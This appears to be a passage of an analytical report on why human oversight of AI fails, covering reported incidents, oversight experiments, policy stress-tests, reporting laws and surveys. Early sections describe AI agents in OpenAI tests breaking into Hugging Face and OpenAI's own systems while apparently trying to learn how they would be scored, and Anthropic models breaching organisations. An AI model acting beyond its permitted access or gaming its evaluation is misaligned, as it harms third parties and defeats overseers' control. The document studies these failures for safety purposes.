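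OpenAI's new rule for responders is more important than the additional alert. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They would therefore need a reason to continue a test, when on 27 June they apparently needed one to stop it. But the rule will sometimes stop harmless tests, and a company under pressure to release a model may start to resent the interruptions.

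### Comparing the two accounts of the breach

The two reports agree on the main events in July but differ over the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. In July, Fortune (2026) had read Hugging Face's findings as pointing to the same motive. After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored. They already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained them.

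Removing the answers from the internet would help if the agents were trying to steal them, but would help much less if they wanted to know how to satisfy an imagined examiner. Wijk and colleagues' interpretation has more direct evidence behind it, although they relied heavily on AI to search the material. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warned that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing and might have made the deception look more innocent than it was.

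OpenAI first gave the outside investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the limitations of that selection and asked for more. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a broader search, which led them to revise their report substantially. Someone with only the first set could have described the break-in well but misunderstood how it began.

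The independent investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, mostly about the agents. The official period began on 26 June, which excluded the sighting in May, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators spent six days on site and could not examine OpenAI's infrastructure directly.

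The finding that escalation was missing therefore relies on OpenAI's own account. It is fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent a warning that its own staff failed to act on. The account's omissions are more worrying, because no outsider has established what the team that noticed the agent in May told its managers, or why someone approved the restart on 7 July.

OpenAI's more flattering claims warrant more caution. It reported that the safeguards in its public products would have caught the dangerous behaviour. Wijk and colleagues thought one kind of safeguard would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside their remit.

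OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the independent report. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also disclosed that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their wording, though they stood by their conclusions. An accident board faces less of this pressure because it does not need an invitation. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the independent one is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but the independent report covers less of the company's conduct.

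### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed a similar problem on 30 July 2026. Its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, described a halt to external cybersecurity tests and a pause of several weeks in some higher-risk training.

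A misconfigured test is a form of inadequate validation, because somebody started it without confirming that it would stay within its limits. The pause in training shows that people with authority eventually acted, but not how long a warning took to reach them. The other three failure types are *not examined* on these facts.

The delay was also long in a case involving a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI agent gained access on 18 June 2026, the government was told 12 weeks later, on 10 September, and a parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. The developer may have first noticed the access in September, which would mean its monitoring was poor, or in June, which would mean the monitoring worked but the warning stalled or managers chose not to pass it on. The three dates don't show which explanation is correct, so all four types are *not examined*.

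### Interface defects without an operator

The sailor steering the USS John S. McCain had a screen that could mislead him. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents at once, too many for a person to follow each one, so an interface defect may seem impossible.

But the on-call staff still used an interface. They received alerts, examined records of the agents' activity and needed a way to stop a test. An alert that described a break-in as a routine software error, or a stop command that was hard to find, would have had much the same effect as a bad cockpit display. Monitoring dashboards and stop controls should therefore count as interfaces.

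Alert routing, which determines who receives an alert, is harder to classify. If a monitoring tool labels an agent's escape attempt as a network fault and sends the alert to network engineers, the label is an interface defect because it misrepresents what happened. If the label is accurate but nobody has decided which team handles escape attempts, the failure is in governance. Both problems may occur together, and an outsider would need to see the alert to tell them apart.

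The A/B results for the GPT-4o update were apparently accurate about what users liked, but OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy to display beside them. The fault was inadequate validation, not an interface defect, which occurs when a system has the relevant information but presents it badly. Redesigning the dashboard would not have corrected the problem.

By this standard, the published evidence doesn't establish an interface defect at OpenAI in June. The responders traced the alert to the correct test and identified the message board, so they seem to have understood the alert well enough. It is less clear whether their controls were adequate. OpenAI is developing tools that would let responders stop tests "quickly and conclusively", which suggests that this was previously difficult. On 19 July the agents continued to gain access to OpenAI's own systems between the alert and the first attempts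 to stop them. However, the responders must have spent some of that time working out what was happening, and OpenAI does not report that anyone tried to stop a test and found the controls inadequate.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the important screen would be the one OpenAI's reviewers used to read the conversations. A reviewer who saw only a few flagged sentences could reach a different judgement from one who read several days of messages. The public dispute has focused on who made the decision, and much less on what that person had seen.

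### Coding the developers' cases

| Failure type | GPT-4o update | Tumbler Ridge | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface defect | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined. OpenAI plans better stop controls but reports no failed attempt to use the old ones |
| Missing escalation | Found, though the warning was vague. Testers' unease did not prevent the launch | Found. OpenAI considered telling the police and did not | Found. Warnings in May and June did not lead to a halt |
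| Governance breakdown | Found. Concerns about behaviour had no formal power to block a launch | Not examined. The plaintiffs' claim that public relations staff intervened is unproved, and OpenAI denies it | Found. OpenAI acknowledged a need for clearer ownership and decision rights |
| Inadequate validation | Found. No launch test measured sycophancy | Not examined. Whether OpenAI had tested its ability to recognise a returning user is unknown | Found. OpenAI used tasks that were probably impossible and an environment that did not contain the agents |

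The governance entry for the Hugging Face breach is the most open to dispute, because a company can promise clearer rules without admitting that the old ones were unclear. Even so, the on-call staff, the response leaders and whoever approved the restart appear to have worked from different information, and OpenAI said the incident had shown that it needed to improve coordination between teams.

The empty interface row does not show that interfaces matter less for AI developers, because OpenAI's engineers had their own reasons to write about tests, training and security, and the outside investigators had agreed not to examine the response. Inadequate validation may also be the easiest failure for a company to admit, because the company can promise another test, whereas admitting that a manager ignored a warning invites questions about the manager. OpenAI did admit to a bad launch decision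 in 2025 and to missed signals in 2026, but the wish to avoid such questions may make its accounts of organisational failures shorter and less specific.

### What an investigator needs to see

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) proposed a way to investigate agents' failures. They distinguish factors in the system, such as its training data, from factors in the context, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. They also include what they call cognitive factors, such as an agent misunderstanding a request. They argue that telling these apart requires logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used.

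By these standards, Wijk and colleagues had excellent logs but limited access. The transcripts included the agents' reasoning, which let them discover the mistaken belief about scoring. But OpenAI had deactivated the model responsible for most of the attack, so the investigators could not rerun it to see whether it would have behaved differently on solvable tasks. They also had to ask OpenAI for data from its infrastructure rather than search it themselves.

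METR has called for broader investigations that would also trace misbehaviour to its origins in training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. It acknowledges that such investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Even complete access to the agents would not explain the human decisions. An agent's log can show when it first reached the internet, but not why the on-call staff let the test continue. An investigator would need the alert as it appeared on their screen, their messages to each other, the instructions they were following and the name of whoever could overrule them. For Tumbler Ridge, the equivalent records are the flagged conversations, the reviewers' recommendation and managers' stated reason for rejecting a referral. The Robodebt commission could demand such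 records from the Australian government, but people investigating OpenAI by invitation do not have that power.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, called for companies to grant "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", and for legislation to compel it after serious incidents if they refused. The comparison is useful. The NTSB also depends on companies for data, as it did in Tempe, but the important difference is that it chooses its own questions and writes its own conclusions.

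OpenAI has since moved part of the way towards this. In November 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company. They would assess its safeguards and monitoring systems as well as its models, and the arrangements include discussions with employees and a process for settling disputes. Embedded assessors could notice an ignored alert while the test is still running, if the company lets them see the alerts and the decisions its staff make about them.

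## Experiments, policy tests and surveys

Inquiries, accident reports and incident databases start from failures, so they rarely show how often people using the same interface, or companies with the same unclear chain of command, came to no harm. Experiments can fill part of this gap because researchers decide what each participant sees and know which of the machine's outputs are wrong. Other researchers have applied written rules to imaginary or past cases to see where the rules fail. Surveys reach companies whose failures never became public.

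### The hiring and lending experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether human overseers would stop an AI from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the test.

In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for job performance. They also received a loan that tripled in value, and could repay as much as they liked. The researchers used the results to train models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" models did not.

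That summer, 1,411 professionals in recruitment and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a fair AI and a third had advice from a generic one. The screen showed grades for each applicant's characteristics and an overall grade. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate and that relying on the fair one would not. Participants followed the advice of both AIs equally often.

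Participants followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The researchers call this *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, and contrast it with automation bias.

The generic AI still changed the outcome. Participants who decided alone favoured women, but those who used the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not reduce bias over nationality.

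People can resist an AI's advice and still pass on its bias. If the advice made each participant five percentage points more likely to choose a man, about 50 more men would get the job over 1,000 choices, though no participant would appear to be following the AI. A low rate of agreement with an AI is therefore poor evidence that its overseers are correcting its faults.

The experiment can't show whether the grades and the warning helped, because everyone who had an AI also had both. Participants also had a financial reason to ignore the warning. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and the generic models predicted this correctly about 91 to 92 per cent of the time, against 84.5 per cent for the fair ones. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time.

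Recruiters face a similar conflict at work. Thirteen of the professionals volunteered for follow-up interviews and workshops, where they described their role as representing their employer. They were unwilling to challenge its guidelines and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) summarises this as "Professionals often prioritised company interests over fairness", but does not mention that there were 13 professionals. The finding suggests that an organisation's norms affect how its staff oversee an AI, but nobody randomised those norms, so the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers could test this directly by telling half the participants that their employer audits its hiring for bias and the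 other half that it cares most about results.

### Do better displays help people catch errors?

Psychologists studied how people oversee automation long before today's AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Parasuraman and Riley with showing in 1997 that people monitoring a machine become less vigilant over time. It also cites Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky judges, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their old habits, a change that an hour-long experiment would have missed.

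Recent experiments have concentrated on the display. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer. The existing display listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, and participants who used it missed small errors with serious effects. The researchers then built an interface that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. If someone asked for a hotel "near the conference", for example, such an interface could show that the agent had taken "near" to mean within five kilometres. Participants found errors faster with the new interface and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate.

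*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar result from one of its three studies, which used visual pattern puzzles. Seeing the AI's prediction made participants more accurate. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

Explanations helped more on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. Participants who read explanations written by a language model were the most likely both to accept the AI's correct answers and to recover from its wrong ones. This may be because readers can check a written argument line by line, while an explanation of a visual pattern may be as hard to check as the pattern itself.

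The researchers recommend measuring people's responses to right and wrong outputs separately, because overall accuracy can hide a failure of oversight. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A person who accepts every answer catches no errors and gets 90 right. Another person who corrects five of the ten errors but wrongly changes five good answers also gets 90 right.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that earlier studies disagree about whether explanations help when the AI is wrong. Some found that complicated explanations misled people, while another found that causal explanations helped them recognise when the AI was unreliable. Misleading pictures often persuaded people more than misleading text. When the picture and the text conflicted, people were more likely to question the AI.

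A different approach, *cognitive forcing*, makes people think before they accept an answer, for instance by showing them the AI's suggestion only after they have made their own decision. A 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, cited in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance. It also takes time, which a reviewer with a long queue may not have.

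The evidence that display changes alter behaviour is good, but it does not show that more information reduces missed errors. In two of the experiments above, participants became more confident without becoming more accurate. This could make later steps in the oversight sequence worse, since someone who feels sure has less reason to consult a colleague or report a doubt. Neither experiment appears to have tested this. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), which concerns how people assign responsibility when a person works with an AI, lists escalation as a behaviour that still needs research.

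These experiments examine what people do with an AI's output, which the Epic sepsis study did not. But they mostly test whether a person notices an error, not whether anyone with authority then acts on it.

### Why a screen is easier to change than an organisation

A researcher can give every participant a different screen with a few lines of code, but an organisation's rules apply to everyone in it, so a fair test of them has to compare whole teams or departments. If the 1,411 professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had worked in departments of 50, each with its own rules on overriding the AI, the researchers would have had only 28 departments to compare.

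Authority is also hard to imitate in an online study, because participants have no manager or colleagues and no career to protect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding an AI should not harm employees' careers, even when their employer measures how many cases they complete. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) adds that employees need to know their colleagues and supervisors will recognise their interventions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but leave reviewers without the time, authority or protection to exercise it. These arguments are plausible given the Robodebt and Tempe cases, but they are not experimental results.

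In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues summarise a 2025 seminar whose participants counted time, resources and clear roles among the things that support good oversight. But when they suggest comparing oversight designs, their example is to vary the interface rather than any of these conditions.

#### Workload

Experimenters sometimes remove the effects of workload on purpose. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were accurate with the help of different displays, such as the model's confidence score or two AI arguments for opposite conclusions. To control for differences in speed, the researchers analysed only each person's first 42 tasks. This makes the displays easier to compare, but the results don't show how people perform over a longer caseload, such as a benefits officer's.

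That workload can differ greatly between AI systems with similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test called READY, in which two systems working alone were only 0.3 points apart in accuracy. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its cases and the other 29.6 per cent. In an office with 10,000 cases a week, the first would require 960 more reviews, about a third more, and a manager who compared only the accuracy figures would not see the need for extra reviewers.

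The same source cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI agent systems in use across 26 fields. Seventy-four per cent of the systems relied mainly on people to evaluate results, so a shortage of reviewers would affect most of them.

#### Authority and escalation routes

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, came closer to testing an organisation. It studied human workers who stepped into customer service chats that involved an AI. Their interventions worked better for some types of escalation than for others.

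From this the researchers infer a trade-off in how firms arrange the work. Staff who mainly supervise the AI may notice sooner that a customer is getting upset and may be more willing to step in. Staff who also handle their own customers keep a wider range of skills but may intervene too late. The researchers conclude that neither arrangement is better in every respect and present both as options for managers. The two arrangements still need to be compared directly.

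Staff authority over AI decisions already varies between workplaces, so researchers could also study it by comparing them. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a qualitative study, clinicians treated evaluating and overriding an AI as part of their job. In finance, the system made the decision and staff had to explain it to the customer. In management, staff could depart from the system's recommendation but had to justify doing so. Researchers could compare how many errors each group catches, though the jobs differ in many other ways.

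Longer studies of real work can also reveal problems that a single session would miss. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months following eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant. Three months is long enough for habits to form, but eight people are too few to show which rules work best.

None of these studies randomly varied an overseer's authority to override the AI, or the route a warning took to a manager. Some rules of this kind would be fairly easy to test in a drill. Researchers could give two sets of teams the same simulated alerts, then count the missed attacks and unnecessary pauses in each set. One set would follow OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts, and the other would need a positive reason to stop.

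Until somebody runs experiments of this kind, the larger amount of experimental evidence about interfaces mainly shows that interfaces are easier to study, and is not a reason to think they cause more harm than organisational failures.

### Putting 75 cases to university policies

In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and tested each university's documents against 15 scenarios, making 75 cases. The test was whether the documents led to an accountable decision, which required a named decision-maker, criteria, a procedure that the affected person could follow, and a way to have the decision reviewed.

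In one scenario, a student openly sends an AI to attend class in her place. The universities had rules on attendance and privacy, but these did not fully cover the case. A student might learn from them that she should ask her lecturer, but the lecturer had no stated grounds for agreeing or refusing.

The scenarios came in sets of three that kept the activity similar and gave the AI more independence each time.

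| What the AI does | Complete route to a decision | No complete route |
|---|---|---|
| Assists a person | 16 | 9 |
| Carries out a delegated task | 4 | 21 |
| Acts on its own with little review | 0 | 25 |

Of the 55 cases without a complete route, 50 had an authority gap. In all 50, the documents named a responsible role but gave it insufficient criteria or procedure. Poudyal classed the other five as near misses because the documents almost met the standard. Every serious failure he found therefore involved an authority gap, sometimes along with a missing safeguard or a failure to recognise the activity at all.

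The total of 50 authority gaps depends partly on how demanding the scenarios were. Poudyal scored authority from 0 to 3, and no case scored 0. The 25 most extreme cases averaged exactly 1, so each must have scored 1, which counts as a gap, and together they make up half of the total. Few universities would have written rules for an AI that represents a student in an appeal by itself, and Poudyal describes these scenarios as stress conditions, not forecasts. But the other 50 cases, where people kept more control, produced the other 25 gaps.

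The universities' staff may handle such cases better than the documents suggest. Poudyal read only public documents, so he would have missed internal procedures or a dean who settles questions by telephone. He was also the only coder, and his rules were strict, with a single missing element enough to fail a case. But he fixed the scenarios, documents and scoring rules before he began, which made it harder to adjust them to get a preferred result.

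The study is useful for comparing causes because it did not select universities that had suffered an AI failure. If unclear authority is common in ordinary organisations, finding it after an accident is weaker evidence of the cause than it seems. An investigator would also need evidence that somebody tried to act and could not, or that two people each waited for the other. In Hawaii, for example, the missing second approval had an identifiable effect.

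Poudyal's result also suggests a weakness in appointing a responsible person, which organisations often do after a scandal. The universities had already named roles, so adding another would not have closed any of the 50 gaps unless it came with criteria, a procedure and a route for review.

### When the law requires a report

Escalation can also mean passing a warning outside the organisation, to a regulator or another government. Two recent laws define when an AI developer must do this. Sidhu and colleagues set out the definitions and deadlines in the EU AI Act and in SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models.

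| | EU AI Act: "serious incident" | SB 53: "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, where this materially increases catastrophic risk |
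| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, object that under SB 53 even the theft of a model's weights is not reportable until it has caused harm. (They quote a version of the clause that also mentions property damage, which Sidhu and colleagues' quotation does not.)

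Gomez and colleagues use the term *detection asymmetry* for cases where the developer sees the event and other people see the harm, so nobody can tell that the legal conditions have been met. For example, if thieves copy a model that could help someone make a nerve agent, the developer may discover the theft within hours but never learn what the thieves did with the model. A hospital may later treat the victims without knowing that an AI was involved. The World Health Organization avoids this problem for a few diseases, including smallpox, by requiring countries to report even a single case.

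Unlike the other triggers in SB 53, the fourth does not require anyone to be hurt, but it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit that behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested on hacking, not on escaping OpenAI's controls, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies. They could also disagree about whether the agents' conduct was deceptive or materially increased catastrophic risk. A duty to report would have done little in June 2026 anyway, because the warning had not yet reached OpenAI's own response leaders.

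#### Harm that builds up gradually

Laws written around single events can also miss harm that accumulates. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the chatbot Grok, which users used to make sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Someone assessing each image alone might call the harm moderate. They also cite an incident that began on no particular day. OpenAI disclosed that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

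One proposed solution comes from banking, where banks expect some fraud, track losses against a normal level and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. An AI developer could similarly report a sudden rise in the share of users at risk. This would avoid both constant reporting and no reporting at all, but developers would first have to agree on what to count. Basing the tolerance on current rates would also treat the existing level of harm as normal.

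Some of the legal thresholds are hard to apply and others are very high. A developer has no simple way to measure whether it has infringed a duty that protects fundamental rights. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both figures.

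### What happened to ten real incidents

Gomez and colleagues designed a framework of eight criteria for deciding whether an incident calls for international coordination, and tested it on ten incidents. They then compared the wording of the two laws with the difficulties they had met, without applying either law to the incidents. They therefore identified ways the laws could miss incidents, but did not measure how many the laws miss.

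The framework escalated five of the ten cases, including a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. It issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. One discarded case was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Another concerned military targeting, which existing rules often exclude.

The third discarded case was the Tumbler Ridge shooting, a clear example of a failure to escalate. The first test in Gomez and colleagues' framework is whether AI helped to cause the harm, and they treated ChatGPT as a place where someone might have detected the danger, not as a cause of it. Excluding the case is defensible for their purpose, because a domestic shooting may not need an international response. But a reporting system with the same first test would leave out cases in which people ignored what an AI system had correctly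 flagged.

Two of the five escalations are doubtful by the framework's own rules, which require an incident to reach severity level 4 unless it meets an automatic trigger. According to the paper, the Grok images and the psychological harm to chatbot users qualified once the researchers assessed many small harms together. But both cases scored 3 in several categories of harm and 4 in none, and the framework had no way to combine the scores. The researchers seem to have judged that these cases ought to escalate and then found that the scale did not support escalation. This strengthens their criticism of severity scales but makes the count of five less reliable.

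They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the incidents differently. They chose the ten to cover particular kinds of risk, so the sample can't show what proportion of all AI incidents would go unreported.

### What executives report

Surveys can cover far more organisations than an inquiry can, but they rely on what people choose to tell them. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* presents a survey of 3,221 executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. The polling company Censuswide collected the answers between 14 and 24 September 2026.

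Eighty per cent of the companies surveyed said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or most senior executives in the past year. Of those, 40 per cent (32 per cent of all the companies surveyed) reported changing their AI governance policy or framework in response.

IBM sells AI technology and consulting, including help with governance, so it benefits if executives worry about gaps in their controls. The published figures also have less alarming explanations. Market Business News points out that they come from executives' own accounts rather than an audit, and that a company may have retrained its staff or corrected its software without changing its policy. IBM also defines incidents broadly, including data exposure and security breaches as well as wrong decisions by an AI.

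Some of the 48 companies in that example that left their policy unchanged will have had a minor problem and a sensible policy, so they can't all be counted as cases of missing escalation. To code any of them, an investigator would need to know what the warning was and what the executives did about it.

The answers about responsibility are more informative because they resemble what Poudyal found in the universities' documents. Ninety-eight per cent of the executives said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when IBM asked who was responsible if an AI agent caused harm, only 17 per cent gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. A company can therefore have a committee for AI risk in general and still be unsure who is responsible for a particular failure. Companies may also reasonably assign the job to different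 people, which would spread the answers even if every company knew who was responsible.

Executives also described what they do when they want to deploy AI before their governance is ready. Fifty-six per cent said they continue within agreed risk limits, and 33 per cent said they wait. The published results do not describe those limits, so readers cannot judge whether the first group is reckless.

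An earlier survey by IBM (2026) questioned 2,000 senior technology executives around the world. Two-thirds said they had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control. Their organisations averaged 54 incidents with AI agents in the previous year. IBM defined an incident as an unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct. About 17 per cent of incidents, or nine per organisation, took more than four hours to contain.

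If that average is roughly right, the 2,000 organisations had more than 100,000 such incidents in a year, while the public AI Incident Database holds fewer than 1,500 records in total. Most of the unrecorded incidents must be small faults that no journalist would report. The total suggests that staff often catch and correct an AI's mistakes. The average could be misleading if a few large companies reported thousands of incidents, or if executives guessed.

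IBM also found that organisations that build controls into their AI systems had 25 per cent fewer incidents than those relying on manual governance. This is a correlation in survey data, and IBM sells such controls. Organisations with better engineers may be more likely both to automate their controls and to avoid failures.

Executives are a poor source of information about warnings that were not escalated, because those warnings never reached them. An organisation whose managers suppress bad news might report no incidents to IBM and appear safer than one whose staff pass it on quickly. A survey could address this by asking the staff who handle alerts what they had passed up in the past year, asking their executives what they had received, and comparing the answers.

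## How incident records distort the comparison

No experiment has yet compared organisational failures with interface defects, and counting how often each appears in incident records cannot alone rank them. Such counts leave out how common each condition is where nothing went wrong. They also depend on what investigators noticed, which records survived and how someone classified the result.

### Two meanings of weight

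The "weight" of a condition can mean how much it raises the risk of harm in organisations that have it, or how much of all the harm would disappear if no organisation had it. The two measures can rank conditions in opposite orders, as an invented example shows. In it, 1,000 organisations each deploy an AI system, and 100 of them have an incident within a year.

| Invented figures | Governance gap | Interface defect |
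|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents with the condition | 90% | 20% |
| Share of all deployments with the condition | 85% | 5% |
| Incidents where it is present | 90 of 850 (10.6%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Incidents where it is absent | 10 of 150 (6.7%) | 80 of 950 (8.4%) |
| Risk ratio | 1.6 | 4.75 |
| Attributable share | 33% | 16% |

If *p* is the share of incidents with the condition and *q* is the share of all deployments with it, then:

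Risk ratio = (*p* ÷ *q*) ÷ ((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*))

Attributable share = 1 − (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

For governance gaps, the risk ratio is (0.90 ÷ 0.85) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.15), or about 1.6. The share of incidents attributable to these gaps is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.15, or about 33 per cent. If all 1,000 deployments had the 6.7 per cent incident rate of those without a gap, there would be about 67 incidents instead of 100.

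In this example, an interface defect is far more dangerous where it occurs, but governance gaps account for twice as much harm because nearly everyone has one. A hospital choosing between two infusion pumps should look at the risk ratio. A regulator setting priorities for a whole industry should give more weight to the attributable share, but should also consider cost. Repairing 50 bad screens would prevent 16 incidents, about one for every three repairs, while closing 850 governance gaps would prevent 33, or one for every 26.

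The attributable share is accurate only if the condition causes the extra incidents and removing it would lower an organisation's risk to that of organisations that never had it. This may not be true. Hospitals with unclear responsibilities may also have too few nurses, and clarifying responsibilities would not fix the shortage. The shares for different causes also can't simply be added together. If an incident needed both a confusing screen and an absent supervisor, removing either would have prevented it, so it counts towards both.

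Incident records supply only *p*, the 90 and the 20 per cent. Suppose 90 per cent of incidents involved a governance gap, but we don't know how common such gaps are. If half of all deployments have one, the risk ratio is 9 and the attributable share is 80 per cent. If 90 per cent have one, the ratio is 1 and the share is zero. If 95 per cent have one, deployments with a gap have incidents at a lower rate than those without. Poudyal's study of university policies suggests that the base rate could be high, although he deliberately made many of his test cases hard.

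Small errors in *p* also change the risk ratio a great deal when a condition is common. If investigators wrongly reported a governance gap in ten of the 100 incidents, the true share would be 80 per cent and the risk ratio would fall from 1.6 to 0.7. An error of the same size in the interface figure, from 20 to 10 per cent, would still leave a ratio of 2.1. Claims about governance therefore require more accurate records than claims about interfaces, and there are several reasons to doubt the records' accuracy. Press coverage, companies' disclosure choices and the selection of scandals for inquiries all affect which incidents are recorded.

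### Knowing how it ended

Investigators begin their work already knowing that harm occurred. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) found that people who learned how an event had turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely all along, an effect known as *hindsight bias*. They also changed their view of which background facts were relevant, and were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them. As a result, they overestimated what they would have known beforehand and what other people had known.

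Hindsight changes which documents seem relevant, which matters when an inquiry searches nearly a million of them, as the Robodebt commission did. A memo that predicted the disaster stands out to a reader who knows it happened, but the manager who received it may have had forty other memos that week, several predicting disasters that never came.

The experimental evidence for hindsight bias is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, records three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, finding an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which would put a typical person who knew the outcome above about 73 per cent of those who didn't. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 did not replicate the effect, though Pinto's lack of a statistically significant difference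 does not show that there is none. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that Chen and colleagues also repeated a related 1977 experiment and found an effect of 0.40 among 608 participants. Hindsight bias is probably real, but these studies do not establish how strongly it affects professional investigators who spend months on a case.

Hindsight bias favours findings of missing escalation more than any others, because they depend on judging that somebody should have recognised a warning. It can also make the operator look careless, which draws attention away from both the interface and the organisation.

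People rate the same decision as worse when it led to a bad result, even if the decision-maker could not have known what would happen. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described this *outcome bias* in 1988. It could affect how people judge OpenAI's decision not to report Jesse Van Rootselaar to the police. Had she never harmed anyone, few people would have objected to the company's threshold, and some might have praised it for protecting users' privacy. The shooting shows that the decision had terrible consequences, but whether it was a good decision depends on what the messages contained in June 2025. Outcome bias favours governance breakdown as an explanation for incidents, because it makes a manager's reasonable gamble look like negligence.

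### What investigators look for

In October 2010 a patient at a Swedish university hospital was recovering from heart valve surgery with a temporary pacemaker. Her intensive care unit was running out of beds, so doctors moved her overnight to the cardiology unit, where staff connected her to a heart monitor. A nurse on a routine check found her lifeless. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017), in *One event, three investigations*, compared the reports of the three bodies that investigated her death:

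| Investigator | Time taken | Length of report |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | 4 months | 14 pages |
| The health regulator | 24 months | 18 pages |
| The national accident investigation authority | 33 months | 81 pages |

The hospital and the accident authority each identified four causes, all from the roughly six hours between the transfer and the death. These included the handover between staff, the rules for patients on loan from another unit, and how staff used the monitor. The regulator reviewed the hospital's account and added none. None of the three looked for causes outside the hospital, such as a national shortage of intensive care beds.

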